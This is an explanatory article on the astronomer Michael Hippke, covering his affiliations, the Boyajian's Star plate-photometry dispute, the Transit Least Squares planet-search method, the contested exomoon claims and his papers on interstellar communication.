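# Michael Hippke: career, astronomy and writing on AI

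## From data analysis to astronomy: career and affiliations

Michael Hippke is a German data analyst who does astrophysics research in his free time. His papers are mainly about planets outside the Solar System, their possible moons, and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), which looks for signals or other traces of technology. He publishes under an affiliation with Sonneberg Observatory in central Germany and has been a visiting scholar with Breakthrough Listen, a SETI programme. He and the astronomer René Heller developed Transit Least Squares, a method for finding small planets. Since 2020 he has also written about artificial intelligence on the forum LessWrong under the name "hippke".

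Much of Hippke's astronomy starts from a light curve, a star's measured brightness plotted against time. When a planet passes in front of its star as seen from Earth, it blocks a little of the light and causes a small dip in the curve, called a transit. Hippke came to astronomy from statistics, and finding these dips in noisy measurements is largely a statistical problem.

### Education and career

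The fullest account of Hippke's training is a few lines by Paul Gilster, who runs Centauri Dreams, a site about deep-space research. Gilster wrote them in April 2015 to introduce Hippke's guest article *Exomoons* (2015). He described Hippke as a researcher based in Düsseldorf with a background in econometrics, statistics and IT, who had mastered data analysis at the management consultancy McKinsey & Company. Gilster gave no dates or job title.

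On his homepage, Hippke calls himself a "gentleman scientist", an old term for someone who does research without holding a scientific post, and says he does it in his free time. *Spaceflight from exoplanets is more difficult than you might think*, an article in the magazine Astronomy, also reports that he describes himself this way. The homepage lists many papers, the newest from 2021, but neither it nor the other sources consulted give a degree, thesis, CV or employer.

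*Pulsation period variations in the RRc Lyrae star KIC 5520878*, a September 2014 paper by Hippke, Learned and colleagues, lists Hippke at an "Institute for Data Analysis" in Neukirchen-Vluyn, a town in western Germany. His co-authors were mostly physicists at American universities. It is unclear what the institute was or whether anyone else belonged to it. A May 2016 paper also gives this affiliation, but two other papers from that year list no institution for him.

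In June 2017, Hippke's *Interstellar communication. I. Maximized data rate for lightweight space-probes* (2017) listed Sonneberg Observatory on its title page. In March 2018, his *Super-Earths in need for Extremly Big Rockets* (2018) listed it as the only affiliation. An affiliation need not be a paid post, and nothing in the record points to one at the observatory. The link probably grew out of a shared project, since Hippke wrote a paper with two Sonneberg astronomers, Peter Kroll and Frank Matthai, in 2016, before he listed the observatory as his own affiliation.

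### Sonneberg Observatory

Cuno Hoffmeister (1892–1968), who founded the observatory in his home town, also began as an amateur. According to Inventaire's *Cuno Hoffmeister*, he got his first telescope in 1905. He had to leave school for an apprenticeship in his father's company, where he trained while he kept studying trigonometry. In 1915 he stood in for a drafted assistant at the observatory in Bamberg. He later discovered variable stars, comets and minor planets.

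Sonneberg Observatory's great asset is its archive of about 275,000 photographic plates, the second largest in the world after Harvard's. Astronomers used these sheets of glass with a light-sensitive coating before electronic cameras, and each plate is a dated record of how bright thousands of stars were on one night. The Sky Patrol plates are the most useful for tracing stars' brightness over decades. This programme photographed the sky from about 1935 to 2010 with 14 small cameras of the same design, in a blue and a red band. A second programme, the Field Patrol, took deeper images of some 80 selected areas, mostly along the Milky Way. The site also has an astronomy museum, for which the German magazine Spektrum has announced a special exhibition.

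### The Breakthrough Listen affiliation

By July 2020, Hippke had a second listed affiliation besides Sonneberg. *Low-cost precursor of an interstellar mission* (Heller, Anglada-Escudé and colleagues, 2020) lists Hippke as a visiting scholar of the Breakthrough Listen group at the Berkeley SETI Research Center, part of the University of California. Hippke's *Searching for interstellar quantum communications* (2021) gives the same affiliation.

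That paper begins with a short history of the field. Modern SETI dates from 1959, when Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed listening for narrow-band radio signals. In 1961 Robert Schwartz and Charles Townes proposed looking for laser light as well. More than a hundred search programmes followed over six decades, and none found anything. Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded programme, searches for both radio and laser signals. *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life* (2023), for instance, reports a search for laser signals with the Automated Planet Finder, a robotic telescope in California.

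A visiting scholar is a guest of a university department, so the title links Hippke to the Berkeley group without making him an employee. No source consulted shows when he received the title or whether he still holds it.

### Boyajian's Star

The Sonneberg plates mattered most to Hippke's work in a dispute about the star KIC 8462852. It is an ordinary star, somewhat hotter than the Sun, in the field that NASA's Kepler space telescope observed from 2009 to 2013. Volunteers in the Planet Hunters project, who examined Kepler's light curves by eye, noticed occasional large dips in its brightness. Boyajian and colleagues (2018) reported in *The First Post-Kepler Brightness Dips of KIC 8462852* that the deepest dips reached 22% and that many lasted several days. A planet the size of Jupiter crossing the Sun would block about 1% of its light. The dips were lopsided and did not recur at regular intervals.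 The star is now usually called Boyajian's Star, after Tabetha Boyajian, who led the first study.

Astronomers suggested a family of comets. Some also raised the possibility of a Dyson sphere, structures that a civilisation might build around its star to collect energy. This led the SETI community to search for radio signals and laser pulses from the star, but they found none.

*KIC8462852 Faded at an Average Rate of 0.164±0.013 Magnitudes Per Century* (Schaefer, 2016) added to the puzzle in January 2016. Schaefer assembled 1,338 brightness measurements from the Harvard plates, covering 1890 to 1989. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, a logarithmic scale on which five magnitudes are a factor of 100, so the rate in the title means that the star lost about 14% of its brightness in a hundred years. No star of this type was known to fade like this. Comets were also a difficult explanation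 for the fading, because Schaefer estimated that 648,000 giant comets, each 200 kilometres across, would have had to pass in front of the star within the century.

#### The statistical objection

Hippke replied the same month, with Angerhausen and three other co-authors, in *A statistical analysis of the accuracy of the digitized magnitudes* (2016). They applied Schaefer's quality cuts to the digitised Harvard data and found a similar slope, between 0.12 and 0.14 magnitudes per century. They accepted that the measurements drifted but doubted that the star's brightness had changed.

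To test the reliability of the Harvard archive, Hippke and his co-authors picked 41 stars that were close to Boyajian's Star in the sky, similar in type, and steady in Kepler's observations. If the Harvard data were sound over a century, these stars should have shown no trend. Schaefer's quoted error makes the fading of Boyajian's Star a result of more than twelve standard deviations, but four of the 41 stars had steeper trends because of faults in the data alone. In a separate comparison, one star that had stayed constant to 0.2% during the Kepler mission appeared to brighten by 0.45 magnitudes per century on the Harvard plates.

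The group also proposed that a change of telescopes caused the apparent fade. The measurements of the star up to 1962 came from sixteen telescopes, and all the later ones came from a single telescope with a different lens. The group ran a Chow test, which checks whether two separate lines fit a series better than one. Two lines with a break in 1962 fit better, and neither showed a significant trend. The star also appears constant in the data up to 1976, which is hard to reconcile with a steady fade since 1890.

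The comparison stars are the stronger part of this argument, because they show that the archive can produce such trends, whatever the cause. The change of telescope is a plausible cause but nearly impossible to test, because the old and new instruments overlap only in 1962, with three measurements from one and four from the other, all badly scattered. The star still ranks fifth out of 42, towards the edge of its group, so the result removes the proof of fading but doesn't prove that the star was constant.

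*The Stability of F-star Brightness on Century Timescales* (Lund, Pepper and colleagues, 2016), which Hippke co-authored, widened the comparison to 644 stars. The team assumed that such stars are steady on average and looked for the year at which splitting all the light curves best removed the spurious trends. The best year was 1954 for one sample and 1971 for the other, and the years in between worked about equally well. This matches the "Menzel Gap", from 1953 to 1969, when Harvard took few plates. Eleven stars still showed strong trends, which the team attributed mostly to other faults in the data, though they allowed that one or more might be real.

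In *KIC 8462852 Faded Throughout the Kepler Mission*, Montet and Simon (2016) used Kepler's own images to find that the star had lost about 3% of its light in four years, several times faster than Schaefer's slope would predict. Kepler is far more precise than any photographic plate, so the star clearly did change over a few years. Montet and Simon thought the true light curve for the century before was probably more complicated than either a steady fade or a single jump.

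#### The test on the Sonneberg plates

More analysis of the Harvard plates could not settle the question, but a second archive might. Sonneberg's had an advantage because the Sky Patrol had used cameras of one design throughout. Hippke, Kroll and colleagues scanned its plates from 1934 to 1995 for *Sonneberg plate photometry for Boyajian's Star in two passbands* (2016), which the Astrophysical Journal published in 2017. On each plate, they measured the star against 39 neighbouring stars of similar colour and brightness. This gave 861 usable values in blue light and 397 in the redder band.

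Brightness measurements from single plates were off by nearly 0.2 magnitudes on average, more than the entire disputed effect, but over a thousand plates together determine a trend quite well. The star's measured brightness was constant to within 0.03 magnitudes per century. Schaefer's rate disagreed with the Sonneberg data by 4.9 standard deviations. To check the software, experienced observers estimated the star's brightness by eye on the 119 best plates, in random order and without knowing the dates. The blue plates again showed no trend.

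The group also examined other plate collections, with less clear results. The 156 plates from the Sternberg Institute in Moscow showed an insignificant dimming of 0.046 ± 0.040 magnitudes per century. The 17 most accurate plates alone showed 0.09 ± 0.02, which the group attributed to changes in the photographic emulsion. They set aside the plates from Pulkovo, near St Petersburg, because there were too few, and the German plates from Hamburg, Bamberg and Potsdam because they were too poorly calibrated.

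Three Moscow plates from the evening of 24 October 1978 showed the star brightening by 8% in 75 minutes, possibly at the end of a dip like those Kepler recorded. If the dips were periodic, that date implied a period of 738 days and another dip around 16 March 2017. The first dip observed after Kepler's came in May 2017, two months after the predicted date.

#### Replies and later work

The argument over the star's century-long dimming continued after the Sonneberg result. *Extinction and the Dimming of KIC 8462852* (2017) treats the trend as disputed, citing Hippke. Boyajian and colleagues also report his objection, along with the undisputed fading in the Kepler data.

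The main counter-evidence came from photographic plates at the Maria Mitchell Observatory in Massachusetts. Astronomers there had photographed another variable star, DF Cygni, for decades, and Boyajian's Star was in the same field. Castelaz and Barker (2018), in *KIC 8462852*, measured its brightness on 835 of these plates, taken between 1922 and 1991, and found that it had faded by an average of 0.12 ± 0.02 magnitudes per century. *The KIC 8462852 Light Curve From 2015.75 to 2018.18* (2018) takes this as confirmation of the Harvard trend.

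The Sonneberg and Maria Mitchell plates cover much the same decades, but their slopes differ by more than their stated errors allow, so at least one archive must have a systematic fault that its analysts missed. Sonneberg has the more uniform equipment and a blind check by eye, but two American collections now agree on the other result. Sonneberg also has no data for the years from 1890 to 1934.

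Hippke and Angerhausen (2017) then studied the star's recent behaviour in *The year-long flux variations in Boyajian's star are asymmetric or aperiodic*, combining Kepler's data with those of several ground-based surveys and amateur observers to cover 2006 to 2017. The star's brightness varied by about 4%, with similar declines in 2012 and 2017. To test whether these declines could belong to a repeating cycle, they added the fastest possible recovery to the decline that Kepler had recorded. Such a short cycle would have required a dip around 2008, but the surveys showed that the star was steady then. Any regular period therefore had to be longer than ten years.

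Dust is the leading candidate for the cause of the dimming. The amount of dimming depends on the colour of the light, which points to particles about a micron across, and the 2018 light-curve paper attributes the dips to dust clouds passing in front of the star. The source of the dust is less clear. According to *A Search for Analogs of KIC 8462852 (Boyajian's Star)* (2021), no explanation had yet been fully satisfactory. That paper also accepts the century-long fading as real and lists Hippke and Angerhausen among those who confirmed it, but Hippke and Angerhausen's data begin in 2006, and they call the hundred-year trend disputed.

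## Finding small planets and testing claims of moons: the work with René Heller

Hippke developed Transit Least Squares (TLS) with René Heller, an astrophysicist at the Max Planck Institute for Solar System Research in Göttingen. Much of Heller's work is about exomoons, the moons of planets outside the Solar System. The two have also written about light sails for interstellar travel. Their research on planets and moons deals with dips in starlight so small that noise can hide or imitate them.

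### How Transit Least Squares works

A single transit of a small planet is usually hidden by noise, so search programs combine many transits. The standard program since 2002 has been Box Least Squares (BLS), which models a transit as a rectangular dip in brightness. Hippke and Heller (2019) replaced the rectangle with a realistic curve in *Optimized transit detection algorithm to search for periodic transits of small planets*.

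TLS needs a light curve from which other software has already removed slow changes in brightness. Hippke, Heller and two colleagues wrote one such program, Wōtan. TLS then picks a trial period, say ten days, cuts the light curve into ten-day pieces and lays them on top of one another. If a planet does orbit every ten days, its dips line up. Next, the program slides a model dip along the folded data, trying many transit times and durations, and sets its depth from the average brightness of the points inside it. For each combination it calculates

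χ² = Σ (model − measurement)² / σ²

where the sum runs over all data points and σ is the uncertainty of each measurement. A smaller χ² means a better fit. TLS keeps the smallest value for each period P and compares it with the smallest value at any period:

SR(P) = χ²(best period) / χ²(P)

This ratio, the signal residue, is 1 at the best period and lower everywhere else. The signal detection efficiency (SDE) is then

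SDE = (1 − mean of SR) / (standard deviation of SR)

An SDE of 9 means that the best period's score is nine standard deviations above the average score for all the periods tested. TLS also subtracts a slow trend in the scores across the periods, which would otherwise distort the comparison.

The curved template helps because a star's disc looks brighter at the centre than at the edge, an effect called limb darkening. A planet blocks more light in the middle of its crossing than near the edge, so the dip has sloping sides and a rounded bottom. A rectangle never fits this curve exactly, and the misfit acts as extra noise. This hardly matters for a planet the size of Jupiter, but the dip of an Earth-sized planet is about as small as the noise. Hippke and Heller based their template on the median properties of 2,346 small planets and candidates from Kepler, and it matched the transits better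 than a rectangle in about 99% of cases. The advantage shrinks in the infrared, where limb darkening is weak, and at a wavelength of two microns BLS does about as well as TLS.

BLS saves time by grouping the folded data into bins. TLS uses every data point, because bins would blur the sloping sides of a transit, so it has more to calculate. Hippke and Heller partly made up for this by skipping combinations of period and duration that no known planet has. An 80-day light curve takes about ten seconds with either program. For four years of Kepler data, BLS took 13 minutes and TLS took between 7 and 400 minutes, depending on the settings.

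### Detection rates and thresholds

To compare the two programs, Hippke and Heller simulated 10,000 three-year light curves in which an Earth-sized planet transits a Sun-like star three times. The noise was 110 parts per million per half hour, close to the best Kepler achieved for a star of the simulated brightness. Another 10,000 light curves contained only noise. At an SDE threshold of 7, both programs gave false alarms in 1% of the noise-only light curves. TLS found 93.1% of the planets at that threshold, and BLS found 75.7%.

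A false-alarm rate of 1% is too high for a survey of many thousands of stars, so Heller, Harre and Samadi (2022), in *Transit least-squares survey*, used an SDE threshold of 9, for which they give a false-alarm rate below 1 in 10,000. The 93% does not apply at this stricter threshold, because the simulated planets had an average SDE of only 9.9 with TLS. The simulated noise was also purely random. In real data, neighbouring measurements tend to share the same error because stars flicker and instruments drift, and Hippke and Heller warn that this makes the SDE too high.

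A worked example shows how little signal an Earth-like planet provides. The Earth's disc covers about 84 millionths of the Sun's, so an Earth crossing a Sun dims it by about 84 parts per million. A crossing through the middle takes 13 hours, or 26 half-hour measurements. Averaging 26 measurements reduces random noise by the square root of 26, so the signal-to-noise ratio of one transit is

84 / 110 × √26 ≈ 3.9

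Four transits double this to 7.8, just above the usual threshold of 7, while three give only 6.7. Observing four transits of a planet with a one-year orbit takes about four years. The estimate is slightly pessimistic, because limb darkening deepens the middle of the dip to about 100 parts per million.

TLS also worked on real data from TRAPPIST-1, a small, active star with seven known Earth-sized planets. It found all but the outermost, which had crossed the star only four times during the observations, and a stellar flare spoiled one of those transits.

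### The planets found with TLS

The first discovery came from K2 data, collected during the Kepler telescope's second mission, which ran from 2014 to 2018. In *Transit least-squares survey*, the first paper of the series, Heller, Rodenbeck and Hippke (2019) searched the light curve of K2-32, a star with three known planets about the size of Neptune. TLS found all three and then a fourth, K2-32 e, with a period of 4.35 days and an SDE of 26.1. Its radius is 1.01 times the Earth's.

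Earlier searches with BLS and similar programs had missed K2-32 e, and the group tested whether the new algorithm, TLS, made the difference. The earlier teams had used a noisier version of the K2 light curve. In that version, BLS gave the planet an SDE of 8.9, just below the common threshold of 9, and ranked it behind a false signal at 0.4 days. TLS gave it an SDE of 13.2, but the two SDE scales differ somewhat, so the gap overstates the gain. In the cleaner version, both programs found the planet easily, BLS with an SDE of 21.3. Better data would therefore have been enough to find the planet with BLS, while TLS could have found it even in the noisier data.

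The evidence that K2-32 e is a planet is statistical. The group put the chance of a false positive, such as a pair of eclipsing stars in the background, at 0.3%, and at least ten times lower after accounting for the star's other planets. Nobody has measured its mass. An Earth-mass planet there would make the star wobble by 0.44 metres per second, too little for the instruments of the time to detect.

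The second survey paper, also from 2019, added 17 more planets from K2, again in systems with several planets. In 2020 the survey reported a candidate planet, KOI-456.04, which is larger than Earth and orbits the Sun-like star Kepler-160 about once a year. It remained a candidate because Kepler recorded few transits of planets with such long orbits, and the star's variability and detector faults can produce similar dips in brightness.

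#### The PLATO forecast and rival methods

Heller and two other colleagues used TLS and Wōtan to forecast the results of PLATO, a European space telescope built to find Earth-like planets around Sun-like stars. They simulated 10,400 light curves. TLS found 78% of Earth-sized planets with one-year orbits around bright stars from two transits, and all of them from three. Heller and colleagues combined such detection rates with estimates of how common these planets are, and predicted that PLATO would find between 8 and 34 in the habitable zone, where liquid water could exist on a planet's surface. Earlier forecasts had ranged from 6 to 280.

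Most of the remaining spread comes from uncertainty about how common such planets are. The choice of observing plan matters less. Watching two fields for two years each would yield about a third more planets than watching one field for three years and another for one. Heller and colleagues call their numbers an upper limit because they assumed stars as quiet as the Sun. Forecasts based on the same assumption put Kepler's yield at about 50 Earth-like planets, but most stars turned out to be more active than the Sun.

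By 2022 several other groups had used TLS on data from TESS, NASA's successor to Kepler. BLS remains a practical alternative for large planets, and Hippke and Heller recommend running it first on very large data sets, then switching to TLS for the faint signals that remain. Machine learning is the other alternative. In 2019 Hippke and Heller called for an independent benchmark of machine-learning programs against BLS and TLS, because published tests often lacked comparable error rates. Three years later Heller and colleagues still considered the advantage of machine learning unproven, but AI has progressed rapidly since then.

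### Searching for exomoons

Moons are harder to find than planets. Ganymede, the largest moon in the Solar System, would dim a Sun-like star by about 14 parts per million, a sixth as much as the Earth would. An exomoon's dip also shifts in time relative to its planet's dip, because the moon is sometimes ahead of the planet and sometimes behind it.

In 2014, Heller proposed using this movement. Seen from the side, a moon appears to swing back and forth past its planet and, like a pendulum, spends most of its time near the two ends of its path. If astronomers average many transits of the same planet, the moon's dips should add up to a faint shoulder on each side of the planet's dip, which is known as the orbital sampling effect.

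In 2015 Hippke stacked the transits of many Kepler planets to look for the average effect of any moons. For planets with periods between 35 and 80 days, he found an extra dip of 6 ± 2 parts per million, which would correspond to moons about 2,100 kilometres in radius, between Jupiter's moons Io and Ganymede in size. Heller (2020), in *Astrophysical Simulations and Data Analyses on the Formation, Detection, and Habitability*, describes the result as hints of an exomoon population. A signal of three standard deviations in one range of periods is weak evidence, and it can't show which planets have moons.

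Alex Teachey and colleagues stacked data from 284 planets in a similar way in 2017. They concluded with 95% confidence that at most 38% of such planets have a system of moons like Jupiter's four large ones. The planets in their sample orbit at 0.1 to 1 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, a range that includes the planets behind Hippke's signal. The limit does not exclude his result, since smaller or less common moon systems could still exist, but it does not support the idea that large moons are common at these distances.

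### The dispute over Kepler-1625 b and Kepler-1708 b

One planet in the 2017 sample did show signs of a moon. Kepler-1625 b is about the size of Jupiter and orbits its star every 287 days. Teachey and David Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, used the Hubble telescope to observe another transit in October 2017. In *Evidence for a Large Exomoon Orbiting Kepler-1625b* (2018), they reported a dip in the star's light that a moon the size of Neptune could explain. In *An Exomoon Survey of 70 Cool Giant Exoplanets* (2022), Kipping's group proposed a second large moon around a different planet, Kepler-1708 b, which has a 737-day orbit and only two recorded transits. They called both objects candidates and asked for further observations.

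In *Large Exomoons unlikely around Kepler-1625 b and Kepler-1708 b*, Heller and Hippke (2023) rejected the claims of large moons around both planets. They used Pandora, their open-source program for calculating the light curve of a star while a planet and its moon cross it. Kipping, Teachey and colleagues (2024) published a detailed rebuttal. Both teams used the same telescope observations, as Kipping pointed out in Live Science's *Are they exomoons or not?*, so the dispute is about the analysis.

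A model with a moon has more adjustable numbers than one without, so it can always fit the data more closely. Both teams therefore use the Bayes factor B, which measures how strongly the data favour a moon after allowing for this extra freedom. They quote it as 2 ln B, where zero means no preference and a value above 9.2 (odds of more than 100 to 1) counts as "decisive".

#### Kepler-1625 b

Heller and Hippke's statistics favoured a moon here, with values of 15.9, 11.2 and 7.3 for three ways of cleaning and fitting the data. They rejected the moon because the solutions made little physical sense. In about half of the fitted models, the moon never crossed the star. In the rest, it crossed almost only in the Kepler data, although the claim is based on Hubble data.

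Heller and Hippke traced the signal to a difference in transit depth. The Hubble transit was shallower than the Kepler transits, and a moon that crossed the star only during the Kepler transits could explain this. Limb darkening could also explain it, since Hubble observed in the infrared. Heller and Hippke calculated that a planet without a moon would cause dips of 0.43% for Kepler and 0.37% for Hubble, in good agreement with the data. They also inserted 128 simulated planets without moons into real Kepler data from the star, and 14 of them (10.9%) gave "decisive" evidence for a moon.

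Kipping and colleagues replied that Heller and Hippke's fit had missed the best solution. Heller and Hippke had not shared their light curve, so Kipping's team reconstructed it from the graphics files of the paper. It was identical to one Heller had published in 2019, in which he had recovered the moon-like dip. A new fit to these data recovered the dip again and left an average error of 422 parts per million, against 459 for Heller and Hippke's solution. Their solution also had a moon as large as the planet, about three times the radius originally proposed.

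The reply disputes the other arguments as well:

- **Depth:** Kipping's team agree that limb darkening makes the Hubble transit shallower, but their original model already allowed for it. It also allowed the planet's apparent size to differ between the telescopes, and they found no significant difference.
- **Noise:** Heller and Hippke objected that the scatter of about 619 parts per million exceeded the moon's supposed dip of 500. That scatter applies to single measurements. The dip covers 48 of them, which reduces the noise to about 89.
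- **Data quality:** Heller and Hippke's version of the Hubble data has about 20% more noise than the original one and leaves out 11% of the useful measurements.
- **Simulated moons:** Heller and Hippke found that simulated moons gave much stronger evidence than the real data. They had inserted their own oversized moon, so the comparison says little about the smaller one.

The better fit is strong evidence that Heller and Hippke's search missed a solution. It is weaker evidence for the moon, because Kipping's team obtained a 2 ln B of only 1.6 from the same data, a low value they attribute to the extra noise. Laura Kreidberg and colleagues had also found no moon in 2019, using a version of the Hubble data almost as clean as Kipping's. The 10.9% false-alarm rate came from simulations without moons, so the objection about oversized moons does not affect it. However, that rate applies only to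 Kepler data, and the original claim depends mainly on Hubble data.

#### Kepler-1708 b

Heller and Hippke found little statistical support for a moon around this planet. Their three analyses gave 2 ln B values of −4.0, 1.0 and 2.8, compared with 4.95 in the original claim. The best-fitting orbital periods for the moon also differed, at 12.0, 1.6 and 7.2 days. They also noticed a dip of 800 parts per million about a day before the second transit. It was nearly as deep as the dip attributed to the moon, but the moon could not explain it. "The data do not suggest the existence of an exomoon around Kepler-1708b," Hippke said in a statement quoted in *That’s no moon! Scientists doubt proposed detection of the 1st exomoons*.

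Kipping's team again reconstructed the light curve and fitted it themselves. Their fit without a moon had almost the same error as Heller and Hippke's, about 529 parts per million, but adding a moon reduced it to 508, compared with Heller and Hippke's 528. The new fit gave a 2 ln B of 6.9, higher than in the original claim. Heller and Hippke had doubted the sampling program used for that claim, but a different method of calculating the Bayes factor gave a similar result. On the changing orbital period, Kipping's team argue that two transits can reveal a moon without determining its orbit.

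Both teams obtained similar false-alarm rates, 1.6% for Heller and Hippke and about 1% for Kipping's group, but they draw opposite conclusions. Heller and Hippke argue that a large survey will probably produce at least one false moon. Kipping's team reply that, at 1% per planet, a survey of 70 planets is more likely to produce no false moons than one. This is correct if "one" means exactly one, since the chance of none is 49% and the chance of exactly one is 35%. But the chance of at least one is 51%, and it rises to 68% at 1.6% per planet. A single candidate from such a survey is therefore about what chance alone could produce, although the rate may differ between planets.

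Noise that persists from one measurement to the next could be the cause. *The "Drake equation" of exomoons* (2023) reports that simulated noise of this kind can easily imitate a moon's transit. Kipping's team found no sign of it in three statistical tests of their Kepler-1708 data.

#### Pandora's speed and later observations

The teams also disagree about how fast their software runs. Heller and Hippke wrote that Pandora runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than LUNA, the program Kipping's group uses. Kipping's team timed both programs on 1,000 sets of parameters and found that LUNA took only 1.33 times as long.

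A shortened version of the reply appeared in June 2025 as *Concerning the possible exomoons around Kepler-1625 b and Kepler-1708 b*. It concludes that both candidates remain viable but need more observations. Hubble probably can't provide them for Kepler-1708 b, according to *Kepler-1708 b-i is likely undetectable with HST* (2022), even though the planet's star is about as bright as Kepler-1625 and its transits last about as long as those of Kepler-1625 b.

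Kipping's group has since used the more powerful James Webb Space Telescope to look for moons of another planet, Kepler-167 e. *A JWST Transit of a Jupiter Analog* (Kipping, Cassese and colleagues, 2025) reports that slow drifts had an enormous effect on the 60 hours of data. The two teams had already disagreed about how to remove such drifts from Kepler and Hubble data without erasing a moon's signal or creating a false one.

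## Interstellar messages and probes: the SETI papers

Most of Hippke's SETI papers are theoretical. He works out the best way physics allows to send data between the stars, then proposes searching where that method would leave a trace. Engineers on other planets should face the same limits, because physics is the same everywhere. Astronomers can check the resulting predictions, but each one depends on guesses about what a sender wants.

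### A pattern in fast radio bursts

One of the earliest papers started instead from data on fast radio bursts, which are flashes of radio waves that last a few milliseconds. By early 2015 astronomers had published eleven. A burst's low frequencies arrive later than its high ones because free electrons in space slow them down more. The delay gives the burst's dispersion measure, which reflects the number of electrons along the way. A large value usually means a large distance.

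The lowest of the eleven dispersion measures was 375. In *Discrete steps in dispersion measures of Fast Radio Bursts*, Hippke, Domainko and Learned (2015) noticed that the other ten were close to multiples of half that number, 187.5. These ten differed from the nearest multiple by about 20 on average, whereas random values would differ by 47. The team then generated 10,000 sets of eleven random values. Only five sets fitted such a pattern better than the real bursts did, and a slightly different way of fitting reduced this to one.

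These odds overstate the evidence, because the team had no hypothesis in advance. They first tried to divide the bursts into two groups and noticed the steps after that failed. The simulation tested only the pattern they found, not the others they might have found. Hippke and his co-authors acknowledged this problem. They also described the errors as below 5%, but that means little for the highest value, where even the largest possible error would be 5.6%.

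The team leaned towards a man-made source. The bursts seemed to arrive about a tenth of a second before a full second on Earth's clocks, and so did perytons, a kind of radio interference that resembles the bursts. For the bursts, this pattern was only weakly significant (p = 0.03). Later in 2015, perytons turned out to come from microwave ovens, which Hippke and colleagues had considered an unlikely source because ovens rarely keep such exact time.

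More data soon contradicted the pattern. In *Mathematical Pattern Found in Enigmatic Radio Bursts, But It’s Not E.T*, Drake (2015) quoted the radio astronomer Michael Kramer, who knew of five unpublished bursts that did not fit. Hippke replied that the pattern might be an artefact and asked for the new values to be released. That November, Champion, Petroff and colleagues (2015), including Kramer, published five bursts in *Five new Fast Radio Bursts from the HTRU high latitude survey*. Other bursts have dispersion measures such as 114 and 1,187, which are not close to any multiple of 187.5.

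*The Second CHIME/FRB Catalog of Fast Radio Bursts* (2026) lists 4,539 bursts from 3,641 sources. Astronomers have traced several bursts to distant galaxies and one to a magnetar (a highly magnetic neutron star) in the Milky Way. Interference on Earth therefore cannot explain the bursts in general.

### How much data a beam can carry

In 2017 and 2018 Hippke wrote eleven papers on interstellar communication, some of them with co-authors. They treat the data rate as the number of photons that arrive per second, multiplied by the number of bits each photon carries. For the first factor, Hippke (2018), in *Interstellar communication. X. The colors of optical SETI*, uses the formula

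F = P D_t² D_r² / (4 h f Q² λ² d²)

Here P is the transmitter's power, D_t and D_r are the diameters of the sending and receiving telescopes, and d is the distance between them. The light has wavelength λ and frequency f, h is Planck's constant, and Q is about 1.22 for a round telescope. Doubling the distance cuts the number of photons received to a quarter, and doubling the diameter of either telescope quadruples it. Halving the wavelength concentrates the beam fourfold but doubles the energy of each photon, so the same power delivers twice as many photons.

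A one-watt infrared laser link between two one-metre telescopes one parsec (3.26 light-years) apart would deliver only about one photon every 17 minutes.

A photon can carry more than one bit if the sender encodes information in its arrival time. If the sender divides time into blocks of 1,024 slots and sends a pulse in one slot of each block, the choice of slot carries 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Faster detectors allow more slots, while stray light makes it harder to tell which slot the sender used.

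For interstellar signalling, Hippke compared the lines of common, powerful lasers, including an infrared one at 1,064 nanometres and its green harmonic at 532. Green light forms a tighter beam, but interstellar dust and the Earth's atmosphere block more of it. Multiplying his figures for these three effects shows that green delivers about 1.5 times as many photons as infrared from 100 parsecs, while infrared delivers 1.7 times as many as green from 1,000 parsecs. These differences are small enough that a search could use either line, with a narrow filter to remove most of the background light.

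### A network of relays

In a second series of papers, Hippke examined how a civilisation would connect many star systems. In *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions*, Hippke (2019) assumed that other technological species exist, that some of them want to explore, that their probes can reach other stars in working order, and that they value large amounts of data. The last assumption rules out slow links. At one bit per second, a one-kilobyte greeting takes about two hours to send, but a gigabyte of video would take 250 years. The data rate falls with the square of the distance, so with a relay station halfway between two stars, each half of the route can carry four times as much.

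The premise about travel draws on Hippke's work with Heller on light sails, thin reflective sheets that starlight pushes. A fast probe would normally fly past its destination. In 2017 Hippke and Heller published *Deceleration of high-velocity interstellar photon sails into bound orbits at alpha Centauri*, on how a sail could brake there and stay. In the network overview, Hippke considers a sail that weighs about a gram per square metre and uses only starlight and magnetic fields to accelerate and brake. He gives 1% of the speed of light as a realistic speed for it, at which the trip to Alpha Centauri would take more than 400 years. A red dwarf such as Proxima Centauri, the Sun's nearest neighbour, is too faint to stop a sail this way.

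#### The Sun as a lens

The Sun's gravity bends light that passes close to its edge, so rays from a distant transmitter meet on the far side of the Sun, along a line that begins about 548 astronomical units (Earth-Sun distances) from it. Through a telescope on this line, the transmitter's light appears as a thin ring around the Sun.

In *Interstellar communication network. II. Deep space nodes with gravitational lensing* (2020), Hippke calculated that a one-metre telescope at 1,000 astronomical units would receive about 4 × 10⁹ times as much signal with gravitational lensing as without it, making it equivalent to an ordinary telescope about 60 to 90 kilometres wide. The one-watt laser would then deliver nearly four million photons per second.

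With a kilowatt laser, the link could carry about a gigabit per second. Without the lens, the same laser would deliver one photon per second, which could carry a few tens of bits at most. The lens therefore raises the data rate by a factor of tens of millions. This is less than the increase in signal because each photon carries fewer bits when many photons share the available time slots.

The lens is so powerful that a probe near another star should send its data directly to a receiver behind the Sun. This would take about 100,000 times less energy per bit than sending it to a relay 1,000 astronomical units from the probe's own star.

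Hippke (2021), in *Interstellar communication network. III. Locating deep space nodes*, expects receivers to be between 1,000 and 2,500 astronomical units from the Sun. The Sun's corona, its outer atmosphere, adds stray light to the ring, but this noise falls tenfold between 1,000 and 2,000 astronomical units. Separating the ring from the Sun's edge takes a 2.7-metre telescope at 600 astronomical units, but only a 0.75-metre one at 1,000. Beyond about 2,200, the required size grows again and the receiver becomes harder to keep aligned. A relay that only transmits would do better near 550. The Voyager probes had travelled about 150 astronomical units in 42 years.

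The calculated gain depends on how sharply the Sun focuses light. In an ideal lens the bright spot is about 6 centimetres wide. The physicist Geoffrey Landis estimated that irregularities in the corona would spread it over about 10 metres, which would require a much larger receiver. In other models the blurring is less than a metre, and Hippke leaves the question to future space missions.

#### Searching for a relay

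A relay must be on the opposite side of the Sun from the star it is listening to, so astronomers who guess the star know where to look. Hippke's list of candidate stars begins with Proxima Centauri and Tau Ceti, the nearest single star similar to the Sun. For Tau Ceti, the possible positions on a given night form a line about one arcminute long and less than an arcsecond wide, a search area of about 60 square arcseconds. The line moves as the Earth orbits the Sun, so a real relay would shift visibly within days.

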